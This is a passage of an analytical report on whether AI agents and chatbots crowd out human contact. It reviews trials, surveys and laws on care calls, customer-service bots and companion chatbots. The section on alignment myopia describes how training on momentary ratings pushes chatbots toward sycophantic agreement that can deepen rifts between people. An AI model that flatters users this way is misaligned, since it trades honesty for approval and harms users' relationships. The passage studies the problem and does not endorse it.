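A randomised trial should help show whether AI phone calls make older people less lonely. The trial registry entry *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (ISRCTN, 2025) describes a study at Seoul National University with 400 participants. For 12 weeks, half of the older people get two AI calls a week on top of their usual care, which includes home visits, and the rest get usual care alone. Besides loneliness, the main outcome, the researchers measure how safe the older people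 feel and how overworked and burnt out their care workers are. They plan to publish by March 2027. The entry calls the trial double-blind, though participants will almost certainly know whether they are getting the calls.

The evidence of benefit is limited so far. In *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report good results among people with dementia, but their team includes Naver Cloud staff. *When no one calls, AI does* (ICT&Health, 2026), a trade press article that is otherwise favourable, warns against presenting such calls as a solution to loneliness.

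The calls may also miss some of the people who need them most. *Who is left behind?* examines disparities in how people engage with the calls, using a pilot in Jeongeup, a rural area with few care resources. In the pilot, 2,990 people agreed to use the service and received 12 or 13 calls each. An unanswered call can be a useful warning, but only if someone then visits the person.

### Do cheap agents remove the reason to provide people?

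If an agent can phone every pensioner in town for much less than a care worker costs, the council has less reason to hire care workers. In the example with 100 users, hiring fewer would move people from the group with someone to talk to into the group with nobody. The agent would then compare well with having nobody to talk to, but it would be part of the reason these people had nobody.

Defenders first reply that there were too few people to care for and talk with older people before AI agents arrived. The number of South Koreans over 65 has doubled in 15 years, and the country lacks doctors, social workers and family carers. ICT&Health calculates that a daily five-minute call to each of the 3.76 million Dutch residents aged 65 or over would take about 63,000 full-time workers and cost €3.2 billion a year in wages. But few older people need a call every day. By the same arithmetic, two calls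 a week would take about 18,000 workers, and calling only people who live alone would take fewer still.

Supporters argue more convincingly that AI agents can bring hidden needs to the attention of staff. In Madrid, an AI system that phones people over 75 who live alone completed more than 2,000 conversations in a pilot, and 646 people asked the city's services to follow up. In the Korean city of Pohang, a resident quoted in Asia Business Daily's *'I Have an AI Friend, So I'm Not Lonely!'* told an agent about struggling, and health centre staff then got in touch. In both cities, the calls and chats led to human contact that these people might not otherwise have had.

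This reply works only if there are staff to follow up, and a finance ministry could use the €3.2 billion as a reason not to pay for them. The Seoul trial cannot show whether that happens, because everyone in it keeps their usual care. But Korean districts adopted the calls at different times, so researchers could compare how many care workers each district employed before and after adopting them.

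## The case that business choices and design, not AI conversation itself, do the harm

On the third view, an agent's effect on people's relationships with each other depends mostly on who deploys it and what they want from it. For example, if Pohang had bought the same software but cut its health centre staff, the resident who told an agent they were struggling would have had the same chat, but nobody would have contacted them afterwards.

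The strongest version of this view holds that two deployments of the same model can differ more in their social effects than a typical deployment differs from having no agent, and that people chose those differences and could choose otherwise. Kirk and colleagues prepared five versions of one model, showing that developers can turn friendliness up or down. The view would be seriously weakened if an agent that never flattered anyone, and transferred customers to a person on request, still left its users with fewer people to talk to. Turkle's point that a machine has no stake in the conversation also remains unanswered, since no redesign would give it one.

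### When the quarrel is really with the firm

Suppose a shop owes 1,000 customers a refund of €40 each. Its AI agent settles 600 cases, and staff must handle the other 400 at €6 each. If the shop hides its phone number and half of those 400 customers give up, it saves €1,200 in staff time and €8,000 in refunds. In this invented example, cheaper staff might not solve the problem, because most of the gain comes from people who stop asking for their money.

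A customer in this position may swear at the agent, but the agent is doing what the shop set it up to do. Customers would probably swear at a human clerk under the same orders too. Competition limits the tactic because annoyed customers can shop elsewhere, though they can't easily switch water companies.

Bad customer service is older than language models. The preamble to Spain's customer service law, BOE's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), describes customers who call repeatedly and reach staff who sometimes lack training and contradict each other. It adds that many complaints would never have reached the consumer authorities if firms had run better services. This supports the third view, since much of the trouble came from how firms ran services staffed by humans. But it doesn't show that firms meant to wear customers down, because carelessness would produce the same complaints.

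Companies that sell AI agents advertise the saving in staff. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, quote the Indian start-up LimeChat, which tells firms that once they hire one of its agents, "you never have to hire again". A firm that never hired again would eventually have nobody to take over difficult cases.

### Alignment myopia

Design can also do harm when nobody wants to obstruct anyone. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, describes how this could happen. "Alignment" here means training a model to behave as people want. "Alignment myopia" means focusing on what users prefer in the moment and paying too little attention to what happens to them later.

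The problem starts with a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much people will like any given reply. Then they adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. The score leaves something out:

score in training = rating of this reply

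value to the user = rating of this reply + its effect over the following months

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his sister forgot his birthday. In training, a reply that he is right to be hurt gets 8 points, and a reply that asks whether she has had a hard month gets 6. If the first reply deepens a rift that later does 5 points of harm, its total value is 3. If the second leads to a phone call worth 3 points, its total value is 9. Training uses only the 8 and the 6, so it favours agreement, even though nobody at the company wanted the rift.

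Denton and colleagues list companionship, social advice and relief from social anxiety among the immediate benefits of AI. The long-term social risks they describe are much the same as those in Turkle and in Keeler and Murphy. They cite research in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict. They accept that AI can also help, for example when someone rehearses a hard conversation and then has it with more confidence. They review existing studies and do not test a new training method, and they say training is only one cause of these risks.

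Denton and colleagues want developers to train on signals from whole conversations and from users' lives over months or years. But diary studies and panels are hard to run at scale, and researchers can't easily attribute a user's loneliness to one chatbot habit when so much else happened over the same months. Somebody would also have to decide what is good for a user who enjoys flattery, and Denton and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

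### Tools that don't chat

In a paper presented at FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Ghosh and colleagues trace the problem to the earlier decision to make AI a conversation partner at all. Their argument only partly fits the third view, because the design choice they blame is conversation itself.

They argue that a chatbot gives one fluent answer where a search engine gives a list of sources to compare, and that phrases like "I understand" invite people to treat it as a person. Because the same chat window serves every purpose, someone can start with homework and slide into confiding about their mental health. Ghosh and colleagues recommend several alternatives:

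- Software could offer sliders, simulations or structured search forms, with ordinary language as an extra. They point to Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents that the user uploads and cites them.
- Developers could build AI into existing tools as separate parts, each with a defined input and an output that users can check.
- Robots could help older and disabled people with physical tasks, such as opening doors.
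- The remaining chatbots could give several answers to a question of opinion and show their sources.

Three siblings dividing the cost of their mother's care could move sliders for income and hours of help and see how their shares change. With a chatbot, one of them might consult it alone and get a sympathetic answer.

Ghosh and colleagues want governments, schools and health services to encourage tools without chat by favouring them when they buy software. They concede that conversation suits some disabled people and language learners, and they leave customer-service bots out of their argument, so the paper offers little to customers who have to deal with those bots, for example to get a refund. A tool without chat can also replace a conversation, as when a spreadsheet program corrects its own formulas and people no longer need to ask a colleague. Such tools would probably reduce attachment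 to machines more than they reduced the loss of human conversation.

### Convivial agents in home care

In *Convivial Conversational Agents*, Calvo and Peters (2025) would keep conversational agents but judge them by how they affect relations between people. They take "convivial" from the social critic Ivan Illich, who used it in 1973 to describe tools that serve people who live together and depend on each other. Their field is dementia care at home. Nearly a million people in the UK have dementia, and one model of support needs a case officer for every 40 patients, or about 25,000 officers. Calvo and Peters think the country could not afford that many, or perhaps even find them, so they do not reject agents.

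They worry about what health services count. Community health organisations in the UK log more than 100 million "care contacts" a year. An agent that made a million short calls could raise that number while patients became more isolated. Judging a service by its number of contacts is much like the mistake of rating single replies, and a public service can make it even without a profit motive.

They recommend that before writing any software, designers watch a nurse's home visit and note what happens besides the care itself, such as nurse and patient sharing a meal or personal stories. Designers should interview patients and carers together, involve them throughout, and study the effects on the pair or the family as well as on each user. They should also ask whether more people would be better than an agent. India, Brazil and Peru, for instance, have trained community health workers for roles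 that need less expertise than a nurse's.

One agent that comes close to being convivial in Illich's sense offers voice-assistant exercises for people with early dementia and their carers to do together. A research team designed it with patients, carers and specialists to help the relationship between patient and carer. But Calvo and Peters know of no measure of this kind of conviviality, and the questionnaires they suggest measure how connected individuals feel. Until someone develops a measure for pairs or families, a company could call almost any care agent convivial.

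### The rules in December 2026

People who hold the third view want rules for firms and developers. Some already exist:

| Rule | Must the agent's AI status be clear? | Right to reach a person? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, unless it is obvious | No | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Under the EU rule | Yes, on request | In force; firms have until 28 December 2026 to adapt |
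| US Senate bill S. 2495 | Yes, at the start | Yes, immediately | Not law; in committee as of June 2026 |
| California, SB 243 | Yes, if users could be misled | No | In force since 1 January 2026 |

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms the August date. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* places the duty on providers of AI systems, including those outside the EU. They needn't give notice if a reasonably well-informed person would find it obvious that they were dealing with an AI, but the law firm William Fry notes that the Commission's guidelines interpret this exception narrowly. Duplex would now have to tell a hair salon in Paris that it is an AI. Another law firm, CMS, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

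Disclosure does little to address the two mechanisms above. People who use Replika know that it is software, and telling a customer that the refund agent is a bot does not get them a refund. Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab told Tech Policy Press that a label "does not help" where systems shape how users think. The AI Act also bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. That ban might cover an extreme companion chatbot, but it would be hard to apply to ordinary flattery.

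Spain's law deals with the refund problem more directly. Firms may not use automated answering as their only form of customer service, and a customer talking to a bot can ask for a person at any point. Firms must meet 95% of these requests, on average, in under three minutes, and may not cut off a caller because the wait is long. A dissatisfied customer can also ask for a supervisor. The law covers large firms and, whatever their size, providers of basic services such as water, energy and transport. It took effect on 28 December 2025 and gave firms twelve months to adapt, though its preamble says six. *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, Kiwa's guide for firms, also puts the deadline at 28 December 2026. Because firms still have time to adapt, it is too early to say whether the law works.

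Oddly, the preamble names telecoms among the sectors where poor service is especially serious, but telecoms companies follow a separate law. That law lets them use automated answering as long as they provide a person "en última instancia" (as a last resort), and it gives customers no right to a supervisor.

The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill, would require firms to disclose their use of AI at the start of each contact and transfer customers on request to a person in the United States. Firms would also have to certify to the Federal Trade Commission each year whether they had complied. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the bill on 29 July 2025, and wtfvote.us lists no action since its referral to the Commerce Committee that day. A House bill, H.R. 4954, has the same provisions on AI, according to congress.wiki. The sponsors want to protect American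 jobs as well as callers. Gallego said in a statement from his office that people having a frustrating day "should be able to talk to a real human being".

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also send a reminder at least every three hours that suggests a break and states that the chatbot is not human. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet social needs, so it may cover the general-purpose assistants that most people use when they seek company from AI. It excludes bots that firms use only for customer service. An early draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged, but legislators removed that provision. None of these measures would require developers to track how their training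 affects users' relationships.

### Can rules change the incentives?

Sceptics reply that a firm with a reason to avoid its customers will find a way around any rule. It could answer within three minutes but connect the customer to someone who can't approve a refund. The Spanish legislators seem to have expected this. The law requires suitably trained staff and refusals that answer every point the customer raised, and it puts the burden of proving compliance on the firm. Most firms it covers must also pay for outside audits of their service figures and publish the results. These rules make stalling more expensive, but a firm can still promptly and politely refuse a valid claim.

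Companies have a worse record in how they train models. Denton and colleagues recall that early recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, were built to get clicks and likes. When researchers and platforms saw that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests, many platforms switched to "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether people kept coming back. Pursuing that goal can make addiction and isolation worse. A chatbot company could easily do the same. If it measured success by how many subscribers were still active after a year, it would count a user who had come to depend on the chatbot as a success.

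The word "myopia" suggests that developers don't see the harm. If so, better measurement would help. If they do see it and profit from it, regulators or independent researchers would have to do the measuring. The history of recommender systems fits this second explanation better, but it doesn't show that regulation fails, because the platforms chose their own measures.

### What a right to a person would cost

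The other objection is cost. *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that industry analysts warned the bill could create more problems than it solves. The cost depends heavily on how many customers ask for a person. Suppose a firm handles 100,000 contacts a month, 20% of customers ask for a person, and each of those calls takes six minutes. That is 2,000 hours of work, which at €20 an hour costs €40,000, or 40 cents per contact. If the AI agent is so poor that 60% ask for a person, the cost triples to €1.20 per contact. The real cost would be higher, because a three-minute limit requires spare staff at busy times.

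A right to reach a person would give firms a reason to improve their agents, because they would have to pay for staff to help whenever an agent failed and the customer asked for a person. Without that right, most of the harm from a bad agent falls on customers, who lose time and don't receive refunds they are owed. Customers who prefer a machine, perhaps because the matter is embarrassing, could keep using it.

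Small firms would find such a right harder to afford. The US bill applies its AI rules to any business run for profit and requires an immediate transfer to a person, regardless of opening hours. A two-person web shop with a chatbot would need someone awake all night, and might sensibly drop the chatbot. Spain exempts smaller firms outside the basic services, but it ties customer service hours to trading hours, so a large online shop that takes orders at any time would need staff around the clock. It would probably pass the cost on to all its customers, including those who never ask for a person. That is easier to justify for electricity or water than for a shop whose customers can go elsewhere.

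## Does using AI reduce the time people spend with each other?

Someone who needs help with a spreadsheet may ask ChatGPT instead of a colleague because it is quicker. If AI agents reduce the time people spend with each other, much of the loss should come from small practical exchanges like this one, since most use of AI is practical. Researchers, however, have mostly studied companionship. The best evidence on everyday use comes from a 2026 experiment in which regular users gave up AI for two weeks.

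### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to have used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had an account for at least a month. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to avoid them for one day. Because both groups gave up AI assistants for some time, their expectations should have been more alike than if one group had carried on as usual.

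A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. It also checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those held on a phone, so the researchers could catch people who switched devices. They could not detect Gemini use on a phone and had to rely on participants to report it. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

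Few of these participants used AI mainly for company. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of them, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. Any effect on participants' social lives would therefore have to come largely from using AI for ordinary tasks.

The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group. "Significant" means that, if the longer break had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in 20.

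| Outcome | Effect of the longer break | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 SD | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 SD | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 SD | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 SD | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD | No, narrowly |
| Number of social interactions, from daily reports | +0.15 SD | Yes |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 SD | No |
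| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 SD | No |

Mood and general psychological well-being did not change significantly either.

The result for time spent socialising is less clear than the significant increase reported in the paper's abstract suggests. Averaged over the two weeks, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. The gap did widen by a statistically significant 0.024 SD a day, which adds up to about a third of an SD over two weeks. People may have needed some days to break the habit of asking ChatGPT first. The evidence that they met more people is stronger than the evidence that they spent more time socialising.

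### How big is a tenth of a standard deviation?

If 100 people stood in line from least to most lonely, and loneliness followed a bell curve, a shift of −0.10 SD would move the average person from 50th place to about 46th. The later effect of −0.16 SD would move them to about 44th.

Both figures are uncertain. Based on the published significance level, the true effect during the break could plausibly be anywhere from −0.01 to −0.19 SD. An effect of −0.01 SD would barely move the average person, while −0.19 SD would move them to 42nd place. The later estimate is even less precise, so we can't conclude that the benefit grew after people went back to AI.

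Zhao and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more. When a study finds a significant effect much smaller than the one it was designed to detect, the estimate tends to be too high, because a lower estimate of the same effect would not have been significant. Surveying the same people repeatedly reduces this problem, but a second trial might well find a smaller effect.

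### What people did instead

At the end of the two weeks, the 14-day group wrote about how their social interactions had changed. About 42% of the answers described little or no change, and almost as many described an improvement. Another 9% described a negative or mixed change.

Software sorted the answers into themes. In 19% of them, people had looked for more interaction, such as by staying longer in conversations they were already having. In 8%, people said they had turned to a person for something they would otherwise have got from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes, and others brainstormed with colleagues. A further 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices, and a similar share felt more present when they talked to people.

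Only about one answer in 13 therefore describes using a chatbot in place of a person, which is central to the crowding-out view. Respondents were not asked about this directly, so it may have happened more often. Even slight human contact might be worth having. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who texted a chatbot did not.

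These results go against the idea that AI gives people more time for each other. Participants who lost access to AI saw more people, and their working hours did not rise measurably. Valerie, the budgeting worker in Singapore, said AI had freed her for two-hour lunches with colleagues. If that were typical, participants without AI should have worked longer and seen fewer people. But the researchers measured hours and not output, so participants may have got less done, which most people could manage for two weeks but few could keep up for a year.

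The benefit of stopping also did not depend on how much people had used AI each day. If time with AI replaced time with people, the heaviest daily users should have gained the most. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did see a larger fall in loneliness. This may be due to habit, if people who have asked ChatGPT everything for years no longer think of calling a friend or relative. However, early adopters probably differ from later ones in other ways too.

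### Could something else explain the result?

The participants were volunteers willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who need ChatGPT to keep their jobs would probably have refused, and people who rely on it to get through a bad night might have refused too. The result applies best to people who can manage without AI, a group that excludes many of the people defenders of AI agents have in mind.

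Pay also differed between the two groups. People on the longer break received an $80 bonus if they completed it, and the others received $5.71. The bonus is therefore unlikely to have paid for many evenings out during the break, but it could have paid for one or two before the follow-up survey.

A more serious problem is that people reported their own loneliness and social contact, and they knew how long their break was. Those who had given up AI for two weeks could easily guess that the researchers hoped to see their social lives improve. Some evidence suggests that they overstated how much they had changed. At the follow-up, they reported using AI much less than the one-day group did (−0.43 SD), yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, usage did not differ significantly between the groups. This comparison covers only half the sample and might miss a real difference.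 But people who merely wanted to please the researchers would presumably have reported better moods too, and the two-week group did not.

If participants did go back to their old use of ChatGPT, it is also odd that they stayed less lonely. Perhaps they kept up contacts they had revived during the break.

People who stop using ChatGPT may also spend less time on screens, which could explain part of the effect. In earlier experiments, people who gave up social media did more with others offline. A third group that gave up a different app for two weeks would have helped separate the effect of giving up ChatGPT from the effect of less screen time, but the trial did not include one.

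Finally, more people dropped out of the one-day group, which had less money at stake. After two weeks, 74% remained, compared with 86% of the 14-day group. This would create a false effect if the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed. To explain the whole −0.10 SD, the leavers would need to have been about 0.4 SD less lonely (0.10 ÷ 0.26), with no such difference in the other group. That gap is large, so drop-out alone probably does not explain the result. The follow-up finding is more vulnerable to drop-out, because only 66% of the one-day group and 76% of the 14-day group answered that survey.

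Zhao and colleagues also changed their main analysis after registering their plan. They had intended to compare the first survey with the last, but used all five surveys instead. They report that comparing only the first and last surveys, with a correction for drop-out, gave estimates of similar size and direction. OpenAI funded participants' pay through a research grant but had no say in the study, and the result does not favor its product.

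None of these problems invalidates the result. Because it assigned participants at random, the trial is the strongest evidence so far that ordinary use of AI reduces people's contact with each other. But it is a single trial with a small effect, and no other team has repeated it yet.

### Talking less at work

Nearly a third of workers in an international survey said they now interacted less with colleagues and relied on AI instead, according to People Matters' *Employees turning to AI over colleagues as workplace communication shifts, report finds*. One in four would rather make small talk with a bot than with a co-worker, and the share was higher among business leaders. The survey comes from a technology vendor, the Adaptavist Group, which has its own "AI innovation lead" and concludes that employers should create the right environment for AI.

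These questions would be hard to answer even with a neutral survey. Almost half of the workers had asked AI about legal or policy matters, and more than four in ten about human resources matters. Some of them would otherwise have asked a colleague, but others would have searched the staff handbook. Workers who do talk less to colleagues may also blame AI for a change caused by working from home.

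People were talking less long before ChatGPT. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer analysed 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried a device that recorded short stretches of their day. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, or 28% in total. Pfeifer suspects that technology caused much of the fall and that people now type some of what they used to say aloud. AI could add to this decline, but a survey that only measures whether people talk less than they used to will also pick up the older trend.

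### A year with Character.AI

Companion chatbots could have a larger effect, since people use them for the kind of talk that friends provide. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users in the United States and questioned 439 of them again about 12 months later. Several members of the team also worked on the deactivation trial.

They measured how intensively people used chatbots by asking about minutes of use per day, routines, and how sorry people would be if the chatbots disappeared. In the second survey, they also asked how much time per day people had spent with others in person during the past week, with six possible answers ranging from less than ten minutes to more than three hours.

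More intensive users reported less time with people, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues combined the two findings into what statisticians call an indirect association, by multiplying two coefficients:

(chatbot use → time in person) × (time in person → well-being) = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone whose chatbot use is 1 SD above average would spend 0.17 SD less time with people than an average user, according to the first coefficient. According to the second, each additional SD of time with people goes with 0.14 SD higher well-being. The 0.17 SD difference in time therefore goes with well-being that is about 0.024 SD lower, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 49th.

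The arrows in this formula are assumptions, because the researchers measured current chatbot use, time in person and final well-being in the same survey and could not see which changed first. A man whose friends have moved away might see fewer people and then start using Character.AI to fill his evenings. In a simple comparison of two standardised measures, the coefficient is the same whichever one we treat as the cause, so −0.17 would fit this order of events just as well.

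The first survey did not measure time spent in person, so nobody knows whether the heavy users' time with people fell during the year or had always been low. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for earlier well-being, age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform. This accounts for some alternative explanations, but not for events such as a friend moving away, which could both reduce time with people and increase AI use.

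The second coefficient, 0.14, may partly reflect an overlap between the two measures. Three of the six well-being questions are about loneliness, belonging and support from others, and people with more company will score higher on these almost by definition.

The study also lost 63% of its original participants by the second survey, mostly because they were no longer active on Prolific. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure. A quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots, but excluding these people did not change the results much.

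How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct association with their well-being a year later, which complicates the view that chatbot use is simply harmful. Initial use was associated with lower well-being indirectly, through people who were still using chatbots intensively at the second survey. A year of heavy use may have harmed them, or they may have kept using chatbots because their lives had not improved.

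### Does loneliness come first?

Researchers can get closer to an answer by surveying the same people several times. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed people four times over a year. The study included 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, 979 of whom completed all four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, which included seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions.

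The researchers used surveys from March and July to check whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use and whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness. When they measured loneliness with a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, each predicted the other. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

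Dunn suggests that emotional isolation changes easily, whereas a person's general sense of connection takes longer to shift. That is plausible, but a single question is also a rough measure, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Only the finding that lonely people turn to chatbots holds on both measures, and it probably explains some of the association in the Character.AI study.

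Their other result, if it holds up, would mean that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other, much as the crowding-out view predicts. But Folk and Dunn asked people about their feelings, not about how much time they spent with others. People can feel more isolated while seeing their friends just as often, for example if those friends seem less attentive than a chatbot.

Surveys taken at a single point in time can even suggest that chatbots reduce loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had few human ties. The AI may have made them less lonely, or less lonely people may have been more willing to try something new.

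### Trials that add a chatbot

Random assignment avoids the problem of whether AI use or reduced social contact came first. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof and averaged 6.6 days a week.

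Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, satisfaction with their social lives, or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5) and after two weeks, but not after three. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a chatbot satisfied people's need for company. But participants rated what they wanted or needed at that moment, so a higher score could mean either that Replika had made them more sociable or that it had left them feeling deprived.

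Replika was not especially habit-forming. Among those who answered a survey four weeks later, 22% of the Replika group had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing.

Some participants thought the chatbot had affected their relationships with family and friends. The more humanlike they found it, the larger and more positive they judged that effect. But they did not score significantly higher on the broader scale of social health, so their relationships may not have actually improved.

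*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a larger trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some to an engaging one, and the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. These differences had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Like the trial in which Kirk and colleagues varied a model's friendliness, this one compares kinds of chatbot use. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show what would have happened without a chatbot.

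Participants socialised slightly less over the four weeks. Guingrich and Graziano note that the study had no control group, so the decline could reflect a trend in the wider population, such as people staying in when the weather turns cold. Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer also socialised less, but they chose how long to talk, and people with few social plans have more time for it.

These trials added friendly chat with an AI, while the deactivation trial took ChatGPT away, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A person who starts spending ten minutes a day on Replika can take the time from television and still ask a colleague for help with a spreadsheet. Losing ChatGPT, however, means having to get dozens of small answers from somewhere else. If AI replaces conversation with people mainly by answering practical questions, a trial that adds friendly chat would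 detect little of this effect.

The Replika trial was also too small to find an effect of 0.10 SD. A common rule of thumb for a trial that measures each person once gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in SD)²

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.10 SD takes about 1,600 people per group. The Replika trial had fewer than 80 per group, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 SD or more. Its null result rules out a large change over three weeks, but not a small one.

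Using AI can also lead people to talk to each other. In another experiment by Dunn's group, described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and the rest used AI for an unrelated task. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. This supports the view that the effect on contact depends on what people use AI for.

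### A study that could settle the question

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) calls rigorous research on whether AI replaces human contact "urgently needed" and notes that the strongest studies at the time had no comparison group without AI. The deactivation trial has since come close to providing one, but only for two weeks and only for individuals.

A better trial would randomly assign whole offices or student residences to keep or lose ChatGPT, because a conversation depends on both people. If only one worker loses it, that worker has to take questions to colleagues who still have it and may not welcome the interruption. If the whole office loses it, everyone asks colleagues questions and answers theirs. Researchers could then also count the conversations that colleagues lose when someone asks ChatGPT instead of them.

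The trial would need at least four kinds of office:

- Some would keep AI as it is.
- Some would lose it for six months.
- Some would keep AI but lose another app that takes up about as much screen time. If people there talked to each other just as much as in the offices without AI, the cause would be screens in general.
- Some would have an assistant that suggests a colleague who knows the answer. Zhao and colleagues want developers to build assistants that support contact between people, and these offices would test whether better design can undo the loss.

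Researchers should pay all the groups equally so that people do not drop out of one more than another. Volunteers could carry recorders like those in the studies Pfeifer analysed, so that researchers could count spoken words instead of relying on volunteers' memory. Colleagues whose voices the devices pick up would have to agree.

Such a trial would have to be large. People in the same office resemble each other, so 20 colleagues provide less information than 20 strangers. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

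1 + (people per office − 1) × similarity within offices

where similarity runs from 0, for colleagues no more alike than strangers, to 1, for colleagues who are identical. With 20 people per office and a similarity of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The 1,600 people per group become about 3,100, or some 12,500 across the four groups. That is expensive but feasible, since Fortune (2026) reports on a four-week chatbot experiment with 12,365 French adults.

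Finding employers willing to give up AI for six months would be harder. Instead, a firm about to introduce an AI assistant could randomly choose which offices get it first, and researchers could compare those offices with the ones still waiting. But many workers already have ChatGPT on their phones, so the researchers would need to record how much the waiting offices used it.

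## Can a chatbot relieve loneliness as well as a person can?

People often feel less lonely after a friendly chat with an AI, but this doesn't show whether they will be less lonely a week later. Much of the dispute about companion chatbots comes from confusing momentary relief with lasting change. Researchers measure momentary relief by asking people how lonely they feel at that moment, just before and just after a chat. They measure lasting change by asking people how lonely they generally feel, then asking again weeks later.

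### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

The strongest evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from experiments by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They built a companion chatbot named Jessie on OpenAI's language models. In April 2023, they paid online workers to spend 15 minutes talking to Jessie, talking to another worker, using YouTube, or sitting alone without a device. They told a fifth group that Jessie was a person, and analysed only the 37% who believed it. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

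| What people did | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to Jessie, knowing it was an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talked to Jessie, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talked to another worker | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Used YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (could be chance) |
| Did nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Loneliness fell by about a quarter of an SD both for people who knowingly talked to the chatbot Jessie and for people who talked to another worker. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the chatbot relieved loneliness "on par" with a person. But with about 50 people in each group, the rule of thumb for sample sizes gives a smallest detectable gap of almost 0.6 SD, more than twice the whole benefit. Measuring people both before and after makes somewhat smaller gaps detectable, but the experiment could still have missed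 a real advantage for humans. The human partner was also a stranger doing a paid task, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a friend.

The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey itself. That is a large share, but the results held when they included those people.

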